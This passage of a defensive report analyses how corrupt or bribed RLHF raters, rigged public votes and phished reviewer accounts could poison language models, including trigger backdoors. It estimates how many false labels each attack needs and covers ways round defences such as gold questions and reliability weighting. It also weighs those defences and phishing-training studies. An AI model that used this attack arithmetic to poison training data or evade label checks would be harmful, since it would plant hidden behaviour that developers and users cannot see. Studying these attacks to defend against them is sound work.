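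Rando and Tramèr also found that a narrower attack needed less corrupted data. When they limited the backdoor to prompts about murder, corrupting 3% of the data was enough instead of 5%, but the harmful behaviour mostly stayed within that topic.

Honest labels on the same subject are what hold an attacker back, and a narrow subject has fewer of them. Suppose that 1,000 of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 comparisons concern one company's products. As before, honest raters choose the expected answer 75.5% of the time. If corrupt raters supply a fraction c of these labels and always choose the other answer, the expected answer keeps its majority as long as

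0.755 × (1 − c) > 0.5

This holds until c reaches about 34%. The attacker therefore needs around 340 false labels on this topic, or 0.34% of the whole dataset. Reversing the majority on every topic would take about 34,000. This calculation assumes that a topic is isolated from the rest of the data, which is never quite true, but it shows why a broad attack needs so many more false labels. A secret trigger word is an extreme case because honest raters have no reason to use it, so almost no honest labels contradict the false ones.

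An attack that needs fewer false labels doesn't always need fewer corrupt raters, because that depends on how the platform assigns the comparisons. If the platform spreads those 1,000 comparisons evenly among the 500 raters, each sees only two, and the attacker needs about 170 corrupt raters to supply 340 false labels. If the platform gives the whole topic to five raters as a batch, two corrupt raters are enough, because the expected answer then wins only 45% of the comparisons (0.755 × 0.6). Raters who write their own prompts can also concentrate on one topic, and in the Anthropic dataset the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers.

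### From shares to people

In the hypothetical pipeline, 1% to 5% of the data is 1,000 to 5,000 comparisons, or the entire output of 5 to 25 raters. The table below converts the published shares into comparisons and raters in the same way. It leaves out the experiments by Baumgärtner, Duan and their colleagues, and the one in which Fu and colleagues planted names, because those attackers supplied new answers or pictures, which a rater who only compares answers cannot do.

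| Experiment | Attacker's goal | Share altered | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model prefers one chosen answer | 0.3% | 2 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Language model gives one chosen answer | 1% | 5 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers on one topic after a trigger | 3% | 15 |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Longer answers | 3.5% to 4.6% | 18 to 23 |
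| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5% | 25 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers on any topic after a trigger | 5% | 25 |
| Fu and colleagues | Worse answers after a trigger | 5% | 25 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger | 25% | 125 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the comparisons the attack needs go to the corrupt raters, that only one rater labels each comparison, and that corrupt raters falsify every label they give. If they falsified only half of their labels to avoid suspicion, the attack would need twice as many of them, or 50 instead of 25. The trigger attacks also require raters who can write or edit prompts. Majority voting and gold questions, which the next section covers, should further increase the number of corrupt raters needed.

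The damage score of 3 for five bribed raters looks too high in some cases and too low in others. If the raters wanted to make the model generally less safe, their 1,000 labels would probably do very little, and a score of 1 would be fairer. If they wrote their own prompts and wanted to plant a backdoor, or if they handled most of the work on one sensitive topic, a 4 would be reasonable. The developer should therefore consider who controls the labels on each topic as well as how many raters it has.

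### Votes from the public

A developer knows which raters it pays, but ratings from users of a chat application can come from anyone, and one person may hold many accounts. Rando and Tramèr warn that poisoning could become a bigger problem if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare the answers of two anonymous models. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that an attacker could raise a model's position with only hundreds of new votes, less than 0.1% of the total. The attack changes a ranking rather than a model, and moving up a few places among closely matched competitors is probably much easier than changing what a model has learned. A rigged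 ranking could still mislead a developer who uses it to decide which version to release.

In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a single user who could only write prompts and click thumbs up or down changed what a model told other people after it had trained on those ratings. The researchers used this method to plant facts the model had not known, make it write code with security flaws, and insert fake financial news.

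The researchers carried out the training themselves, so the result doesn't show how much one account would matter in a service with hundreds of millions of users. If a developer trained on 10 million ratings, an attacker who needed to supply 1% of them would have to submit 100,000, which would take one person almost three years at 100 a day. Teaching the model a false claim about an obscure company might take far fewer, because hardly any other users would rate answers about it. The danger depends largely on how many ratings the developer accepts from each account and how it samples them, and the leading laboratories do not publish those details.

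### How far the results carry over

All but one of the experiments in the table use a public Anthropic dataset from 2022, a public safety dataset from Peking University, or both, so the experiments are not fully independent. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Fu and colleagues' mixed results on model size give no reason to expect larger models to be safer, but they also cannot show how a frontier model would respond.

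Most of the studies also give the attacker more power than a rater has. The researchers edit the dataset directly, and some choose the best labels to alter from all of it, while a rater in the hypothetical pipeline sees only 200 comparisons assigned by someone else. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the data and found that success fell fairly slowly as the attackers knew less, but those tests used simulated robots and video games, not language models.

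Rando and Tramèr also assume an unusually careless developer, who doesn't check for hostile labels and uses the same prompts for both the reward model and the final training stage. Their preference data came from older models, not the ones they attacked. They note that the attack might behave differently if the developer kept collecting labels during training, as large developers can. New honest labels on a backdoored model's answers might correct some kinds of damage, but they would rarely reveal a trigger that honest raters never type.

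Other limits of the research suggest the opposite, that an attack could need fewer corrupted labels. Collecting preference data is expensive, so Rando and Tramèr could explore only a limited range of strategies, and later work has already found more efficient ones. Pipelines that mix human and AI labels could also give each corrupted label more influence than it had in these experiments. The percentages are useful for comparing kinds of attack, but a developer should not treat any of them as a safe limit. A better test is to poison a copy of its own data and train a small model on it.

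No leading developer appears to have publicly reported deliberate label poisoning, and no outside investigation seems to have documented a case. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. In most of these experiments the usual accuracy scores barely changed, so a developer could train on poisoned labels without finding out. A developer that did find out would have little commercial reason to announce it.

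## Designing labelling so that corrupted work shows

Since accuracy scores seldom reveal poisoning, a developer has a better chance of catching false labels before training. This is hard in the hypothetical pipeline because each comparison goes to only one rater, so there is nothing to check a label against. The developer can change who labels what, how many people label it, and how much weight each label gets in training. These changes cost money, and some also discard honest opinions.

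### Random assignment and overlapping labels

The easiest change is to assign comparisons at random. A corrupt rater then can't pick out the topic he cares about, and two corrupt raters can't arrange to work on the same comparison. The platform should also limit skipping, because raters can use it to choose their tasks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this kind of selective voting in a simulation of Chatbot Arena. A simple classifier based on word counts could recognise most models' anonymous answers with over 95% accuracy. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model appeared, and lifted one model from fifth place to first with about 3,100 votes over 206,000 prompts. This strategy would be easy to spot on a labelling platform with named accounts, because the rater would have to skip 98% of her tasks.

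The developer can also send each comparison to three raters and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that 25 of the 500 raters (5%) are corrupt, that assignment is random, and that the corrupt raters all vote the same way. At least two of the three raters are then corrupt on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of comparisons. The original budget of 100,000 labels now covers only 33,333 comparisons, and the corrupt raters hold a majority on about 240 of them. If they could choose their tasks and work in pairs, their 5,000 labels would decide 2,500.

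The 0.7% figure understates the risk, because an attacker often needs to control only one vote. If each honest rater has a 0.4 probability of picking B in a contested comparison, a majority of three honest raters will pick B 35% of the time. Replacing one of them with a corrupt rater who always picks B raises that to 64%, because B then loses only when both remaining honest raters pick A.

The table below contrasts ordinary comparisons with clear ones. Honest raters pick the expected answer 75.5% of the time on ordinary comparisons, as in the earlier calculations, and 95% of the time on clear ones. The corrupt 5% always pick the other answer.

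| Type of comparison | Labels per comparison | Wrong result, no attacker | Wrong result, 5% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 15.1% | 19.5% |
| Clear | 1 | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Clear | 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

On clear comparisons, voting more than halves the damage from the attack. On ordinary ones, the attackers add slightly more errors with voting (4.4 percentage points) than without it (3.8), although voting still lowers the total error rate. Voting is therefore much better at removing honest mistakes than at stopping an attack on close comparisons.

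More importantly, overlap lets the developer compare raters with one another. Each rater's 200 comparisons now come with 400 labels from other raters. An honest rater would match about 252 of those labels, give or take 11 by chance, and a rater who falsifies everything would match about 98. But a rater who falsifies only 10 of her 200 comparisons would still match about 244, which is within the chance variation for an honest rater.

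### Gold questions and repeated questions

Gold questions have the same weakness. If 10 of a rater's 200 tasks are gold questions, someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of getting at least 9 of them right. A rater who falsifies 5% of her tasks has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all 10 right. These figures assume that raters cannot recognise the gold questions, that the guesser has an even chance on each, and that the second rater chooses which tasks to falsify at random and makes no honest mistakes. To have a 95% chance of catching her at least once, the developer would need 59 gold questions, about 30% of her tasks.

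Gold questions also have to be easy. Even if honest raters answer 95% of them correctly, about 9% will score below 9 out of 10, or around 43 people in a workforce of 500. If the developer used ordinary comparisons instead, about three quarters of honest raters would fail. An attacker who realises that gold questions are easy can answer the obvious questions correctly and falsify only the close calls.

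Nobody has vetted chat users, so their labels need a different test. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences in quality between models to judge how reliable a user's choices are, then filtering or weighting the labels accordingly.

Expert review could cover the close calls but takes a lot of labour. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels an ideal expert would need to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of the four public datasets they studied, the expert would need 100 to 500 labels per rater, because in most pairs neither answer was clearly better. Checking even 100 labels for each of the 500 raters would mean rechecking half of the 100,000 labels.

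They propose showing raters some of their own comparisons a second time. If a rater is careful on a fraction η of tasks and guesses on the rest, the chance that her two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that she has to guess even when she is careful. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches herself 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of tasks does so 86% of the time. Repeated questions often needed fewer checks than expert review, and they do not penalise unusual opinions. However, the model describes carelessness, not malice. A bribed rater who always favours the same brand is perfectly consistent and would pass.

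The benefit of extra checks also depends on how the developer ties bonuses to the results. Liu and colleagues compared a pass-or-fail bonus with one that rises steadily with the score. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the developer's loss from not observing quality directly to about half its original size with the pass-or-fail bonus, and to about a quarter with the steadily rising one.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

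A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' records, but the method works for any items that several people have labelled:

1. Guess the right answer to each comparison by majority vote.
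2. Treat those guesses as true and work out each rater's error rates, meaning how often she says B when the answer is A, and the reverse.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the method has estimated that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first says A and the other two say B. If A is right, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though B got more votes. A rater who is nearly always wrong is useful too, because the method counts her labels as evidence for the opposite answer,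 so an attacker who falsifies every label may help the developer.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when at least three raters vary in reliability and agree only modestly. A developer can also give the model some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human-checked examples. Without known answers, its results mostly follow whichever side starts with the majority.

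Its main weakness is that it gives each rater one set of error rates for all topics. An attacker can label 190 ordinary comparisons accurately so that his 10 false labels count for more. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes attacks of this kind, in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones while raising the error on chosen items. The attacks worked even when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system. Separate error rates for each topic would help, but a rater with 200 random tasks may see only two on the topic under attack, which is too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

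### Checking for collusion

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker variant, justifies a similar assumption on the grounds that participants generally don't know each other. That is doubtful when a vendor puts several hundred contractors in one chat channel.

Colluding raters can be detected because they make the same mistakes. If two honest raters each miss the expected answer 24.5% of the time, both should miss it on about 6% of the comparisons they share. If the rate is much higher, they may be coordinating, or they may have read the same wrong instruction or share an opinion. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses correlations between raters' answers to identify large numbers of adversaries, including ones who cooperate, and tests the approach on synthetic and real data.

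Random assignment makes this check difficult. In the hypothetical pipeline with three labels per comparison, any two raters share fewer than one comparison on average. The developer could send the same 20 comparisons to everybody, which would use 10,000 labels, a tenth of the budget. But 500 raters form 124,750 pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would still flag about 125 innocent ones. The developer would do better to start with groups that have something else in common, such as a recruiter or a start date, and to treat a match as a reason to investigate.

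Some defences work only against clumsy colluders. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added fake workers to labelling data until they supplied half of all labels. A vote that corrected for uneven participation withstood them better than a plain majority vote. But the fake workers answered every task, so colluders who did a normal amount of work would probably be harder to handle. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, filtering out suspicious votes reduced the effect of rigging, but the strongest attacks still raised a model by more than six places.

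### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some false labels will get through, so researchers have also changed how models learn from them. One method corrects direct preference optimization for a known rate of random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, where L is the usual penalty on a pair and ε is the share of flipped labels:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(as labelled) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

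This subtracts the average effect of the flips. It becomes impossible at ε = 0.5, when the labels carry no information. The method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is a poor description of an attack. In the previous section's example, the 340 false labels that could reverse one topic are about a third of that topic but only 0.34% of the whole dataset, so correcting for the average rate would do little to offset them.

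Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt Dawid and Skene's idea to preference training. The model in training supplies a second opinion, so the method can work with one label per comparison. Suppose the model gives A a 90% chance of being better, and a rater who is right 60% of the time picks B. The probability that her label is correct is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

so training counts the label mostly as evidence for A. On a dataset from 227 human raters, the method raised the share of comparisons that a Llama 3 model won against reference answers from 39.3% to 44.4%, according to an AI judge. In a separate test with deliberately added noise, its estimates of reliability closely tracked the true values. The experiments did not include a targeted attack, however, and Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong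 labels.

Guarantees against deliberate label flips are newer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses the fact that flipping a label matters more when the two answers are very different. In the simple class of models it analyses, the size of a flip's effect depends on the answers and not on the label, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot disguise it. The developer chooses a number K and removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. If the attacker flipped at most K labels, and training stays within a limited range, there is a mathematical limit on how far the model can drift from one trained on clean data.

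The researchers tested this by flipping 30% of 160,000 labels. When they flipped the most influential pairs, removal cut a measure of how far the model drifted from the clean one, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour, removing pairs reduced drift by only 9% compared with a method that just kept the model close to its starting point. The defence also discards honest labels. In tests at lower attack rates, this loss could outweigh the benefit, which is a serious drawback for a developer worried about attack rates of 1% to 5%. The developer also has to guess K, and the guarantee fails if K is too low. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related problem, that methods designed for the worst case across many possible datasets tend to be overly cautious and difficult to compute.

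### Strategy-proof training

A rater who wants to influence the model may exaggerate, like a voter who ranks their favourite's strongest rival last. Training is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proved that two existing methods are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single strategic rater could, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that mattered to nobody.

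They also proved that, with k raters, any strictly strategy-proof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is 0.2% for 500 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a randomised version called random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked by lot. Raters gain nothing by lying under this rule, but five corrupt raters among 500 would have a 1% chance of deciding the whole outcome.

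Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. Their method estimates a separate scoring rule for each rater, takes the median, and then chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. If four raters put a weight of 1 on a feature and a fifth reports 100, the average is 20.8 but the median stays at 1. The possible gain from lying scales roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of features in the scoring rule and n is the number of labels per rater. With 200 labels and several hundred features, √(d/n) exceeds 1, so the guarantee would probably offer little protection in the hypothetical pipeline. The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust each feature independently.

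Strategy-proofness removes raters' incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't address bribery, and a rater who sincerely wants a harmful model can report that preference honestly. A median would still limit that rater's influence as long as most raters disagreed.

### Careless and inconsistent labels

These checks will also find a lot of ordinary bad work. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent.

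Some raters let a chatbot do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers on a text summarisation task had used a language model. That estimate is old and concerns writing, not comparing answers. But copied judgments would seriously weaken overlapping labels, because several raters who use the same chatbot are in effect submitting one judgment several times. If 30% of raters did this, the chatbot would supply at least two of the three labels on about 22% of comparisons. These raters would probably pass easy gold questions, and a collusion check could wrongly flag them as conspirators.

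Other raters have no firm opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether raters gave similar scores to very similar items. On a 100-point scale, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points for 56% of the pairs of similar items in one dataset and 37% in another. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. *PLC-DPO* (2026) addresses part of this problem by allowing for comparisons that carry no useful preference, instead of treating every label as either correct or flipped.

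Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the results. In the second dataset, the more consistent raters scored content about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this produces a better reward model. Their result also means that whoever sets the filter can change the majority's verdict without falsifying any labels, so the developer should protect that setting as carefully as the instructions to raters. Screening raters at recruitment is unlikely to prevent inconsistency, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

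Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that shared strain biases many raters at once, in which case a large workforce might help little. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the raters provide only as much independent information as about 48 people. The correlation is invented, and nobody has measured it among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether labels drift over a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or when the instructions change. If labels change across the workforce after new instructions, the instructions are the likely cause. A change that follows a few accounts across topics and work shifts is more suspicious.

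### Filtering out an honest minority

Removing raters who disagree with the rest may remove more honest people than attackers. Suppose 5 attackers and 50 honest dissenters disagree with the majority equally often, and the developer drops 25 of these 55. On average, it removes about 2 attackers and 23 honest raters. The remaining labels look cleaner, but they represent the original raters' views less well, and more than half of the attackers remain.

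Coyne contrasts how two projects from 2022 chose their raters. OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic did not filter them on agreement and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Anthropic's choice suits research into what people think, but it makes a corrupt rater harder to detect.

One reply to the objection is to test competence only on questions where honest people rarely disagree. Repeating questions can also help, since a dissenter with a settled view will usually give the same answer twice and a guesser often won't. A third option is for the developer to limit each rater's influence on a topic instead of deleting the labels of people with unusual views. This limit is probably the most useful safeguard, because a skilled attacker can pass the first two tests. Nobody has to decide which dissenters are honest, though the limit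 may still underweight a small minority who know the subject best.

These measures cannot distinguish a rater paid to express a view from one who sincerely holds it, because their labels would be identical. Only evidence about payment, coordination or account use could tell them apart.

### AI labels as a cross-check

An AI judge can supply a cheap second opinion, and it can't be bribed like a human rater. Adding more judges may not remove their biases, though. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining several AI judges, gives more weight to the reliable ones but inherits any bias they all share. The paper therefore recommends using it alongside human evaluation in high-stakes settings. A judge trained on earlier poisoned labels could also repeat the attacker's preference.

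The developer should use the AI judge to choose which labels to recheck, not to overrule raters. If the developer discarded every human label that differed from the judge's, it would be paying raters only to confirm the judge's labels.

Suppose that one rater and an AI judge assess each of 100,000 comparisons and disagree on 30%. The developer sends those 30,000 to a second, randomly chosen rater, along with 5% of the comparisons where the first rater and the AI agreed. At $1.30 per human label, the total is about $175,000, compared with $390,000 for three human labels on every comparison. The 5% sample costs less than $5,000 and can catch a rater whom the AI judge would miss because she copied her answers from a similar chatbot.

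## Protecting raters and reviewers from phishing

Phishing, in which a deceptive message makes someone reveal credentials or run an attacker's software, is a common way to take over an honest rater's account. The attacker then has the rater's record of passing gold questions and mostly agreeing with colleagues. A method that weights raters by reliability may therefore give the attacker's false labels extra influence, and those labels will take a while to lower the account's score.

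The attacker's options depend on whose account he has. With a rater's account, he can read the labelling guidelines, submit labels and, on a badly designed platform, change the rater's earlier labels. The guidelines may be more useful to him than the labels, because they help him make false judgments look plausible and forge instructions in the vendor's style. With a project manager's account, he can send those instructions to all 500 raters from a genuine address. With a safety reviewer's account, he can read about attacks that still work on the model, close an incident, or approve something that the real reviewer would have stopped.

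### Attacks on people in and around AI companies

In May 2024, attackers sent emails carrying malware called SugarGh0st. Proofpoint, an email security company, counted fewer than ten targets, who all seemed to have a direct connection to one leading US organisation. OpenAI said the group behind the malware emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. If opened, the attachment would have shown a list of error messages while the malware gave the attackers control of the computer. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails. A similar lure could work well on safety reviewers, whose job may include opening complaints and odd outputs from strangers.

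More recent attackers have approached outside experts. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports that the hackers proposed collaborations on AI, then sent their targets to websites that stole passwords. They too approached fewer than ten people. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) identifies the targets as US policy researchers. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* described a campaign that used invitations to fake events to steal Microsoft and Google accounts.

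None of these campaigns was aimed specifically at raters, but raters are easy to approach under a pretext. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes spies who pose as recruiters, or who ask a target to fix code that contains malware. A contractor whose project has just ended has a good reason to answer such a message. Genuine offers of this work can look like scams, as Katya's experience showed. Stolen personal details, such as the contractor data taken from Mercor, would make a false offer more convincing.

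### How often people click

Companies test their staff with campaigns of harmless imitation phishing emails. Verizon found a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 of these campaigns. The rate for text messages and voice calls combined was close to 2%, or about 40% higher, but that figure comes from only 35 campaigns. Verizon's chapter on social engineering doesn't include matching figures for how often staff reported the messages, so the best figures on reporting come from field trials.

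Three large trials recorded how employees reacted to simulated phishing at work, and compared people who received training with people who didn't.

| Trial | Workplace | People | Emails per person | Click rate per email | Effect of training on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | Logistics, finance, transport and IT company | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | 5.7% | 16% more clicks |
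| Ho and colleagues | Hospital system | 19,789 | Up to 8 in 8 months | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the lure | 1.7 percentage points fewer |
| Rozema and Davis | Financial technology firm | 12,511 | 1 | 10.4% | None detected |

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found that the wording of a phishing email mattered far more than the training. They used ten lures at UC San Diego Health in 2023. A fake message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An email about enrolling for staff benefits fooled only 7.6%, although its topic was similar to that of the vacation email.

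Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, graded the difficulty of their lures in advance with a scale from the US standards agency NIST, based on how many warning signs an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Easy lures got clicks from 7.0% of recipients, medium ones from 8.7% and hard ones from 15.0%. Rozema and Davis note that a company can meet a target click rate of about 2% by choosing easy lures. Some of the campaigns behind Verizon's 1.4% may have done this, so a determined attacker could expect a higher click rate.

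Repeated attempts also catch people who avoided the first one. In the hospital trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found that 32% of employees clicked on at least one of eight phishing emails.

### What training achieved

Ho and colleagues randomly assigned hospital employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups who clicked a simulated phishing link immediately saw a lesson, while those in the control group saw an error page. Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 9.5%. Click rates for the weakest and strongest lures differed by 29 points, about seventeen times the effect of training. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's required annual course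 on general security did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

One likely reason is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who left one unfinished, though they may have been more careful to begin with. However, finishing a static lesson brought no such improvement, and Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive version taught something.

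Lain and colleagues found that training increased clicks on phishing emails. The half of the workforce assigned to see a training page after falling for an email clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The page may have given people too much confidence in the company's protection, since 43% of questionnaire respondents who remembered it agreed that it "made me feel safe". However, only 151 employees completed the questionnaire. The lesson was also voluntary, and a compulsory one might have worked differently.

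Rozema and Davis did make training compulsory, and gave it before the test. One group watched lectures, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the control group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons. The margin of error is therefore almost three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one found at the hospital.

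*Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an earlier poster by the same researchers about some 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, was more optimistic. It reported that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37% and concluded, "Training has an impact!" In the later paper, 9.9% of the interactive group reported the email, against 8.9% of the control group, an increase of only 11% that wasn't statistically significant. The later result deserves more weight because the sample was larger, but the control group was small, so training could still have a modest effect on reporting too.

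### Phishing written by AI

Personalised phishing used to take an attacker's time, but AI can now do it cheaply. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,741 email addresses at a university. For each address, software ran a web search, read the first five pages, wrote a short profile of the person and composed an email to match, all for about three cents. These emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with about 4% for generic ones. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each email, 24.2% of recipients clicked, though this group had only about 100 people.

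Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the groups were not quite alike. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among recipients with public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the generic AI-written email, depending on how much information there was. Personalisation itself therefore probably raised the click rate by closer to 50%. However, the software used small open models that are now well behind the frontier, so an attacker today could probably write better emails.

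More information about the recipients didn't make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, about half as often as those with shorter ones. The researchers found that the models strayed further from the facts when they had more information. People with a large public presence may also be warier, so it is risky to conclude that a prominent reviewer is safe.

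In a smaller experiment with 101 participants, AI did as well as human experts at spear phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports click rates of 54% for both, 56% for AI with human help, and 12% for a control group. These rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make such messages convincing. They asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written emails that drew on up to four levels of information, from the workplace alone to a colleague's name and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so this measures stated intentions, not behaviour. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious.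 An attacker who has already taken over one rater's account would get fewer details wrong, because he could look up managers' names and current projects in the vendor's chat channel before writing to everyone else.

### How far these results apply to raters

Click rates vary too much between workplaces for a developer to confidently apply another workplace's rate to its raters. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed over 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations and found significant differences between industries. The trials also tested employees with company email accounts, while many raters are short-term contractors who use their own accounts. The hospital's most effective lures concerned holidays and the dress code. Raters don't usually get paid holidays, but a message about late pay or the next project might affect them in much the same way.

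Lain and colleagues found that the employees most vulnerable to phishing were those who used computers every day but mostly with one specialised program, such as shop staff at a till. These employees reported only 7.6% of the simulated emails, compared with 22% for office workers who used computers more broadly. Raters who spend all day on one labelling platform might behave like the shop staff, although many probably know more about computers. Safety reviewers are more like the office workers. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to companies full of IT specialists.

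The general pattern is more likely to apply to raters and reviewers than any single rate. Training had little or no benefit in three very different workplaces, and in both trials that used several phishing emails, many people who resisted one clicked on another.

### From a click to a compromise

Suppose an attacker sends one lure to each of the hypothetical developer's 50 safety reviewers, and each has a 1.4% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click is

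1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 51%

The chance that at least one reviewer clicks is 51% in the first round and 99.9% after ten rounds with different lures. At the 10% click rate of the personalised AI emails, it would be 99.5% after a single round. These figures assume that reviewers click independently of one another and that nobody raises the alarm between rounds. If training made each reviewer 9.5% less likely to click, the first-round chance would fall only from 51% to 47%.

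A click alone rarely gives the attacker an account. If the link leads to a fake login page, the reviewer still has to enter her password, and that password alone has to be enough to log in. The account must also have access to something valuable, and the attacker must use that access before anyone locks him out. Lain and colleagues found that 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling a malicious file's hidden commands. The true share may be lower, because the company in the study didn't check whether the passwords were real, and for attachments it counted only people who completed the dangerous action.

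Even with that extra step, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting at least one password in the first round and a 99.4% chance after ten. The developer can do much more to limit what happens after a password is stolen. If only one password in a hundred (an invented figure) gave the attacker usable access, his chance of success after ten rounds would drop to about 5%. No training programme in these trials reduced the risk by nearly that much. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the budget on defences that still work after somebody clicks.

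### Phishing-resistant logins

Many companies ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Attackers can get around this with a fake page that passes everything the victim types to the real site. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* describes ready-made kits that do this. The kits also capture the session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, so the attacker can use the account without logging in. In September 2025, one seller advertised a kit for the login services Okta and Google Workspace.

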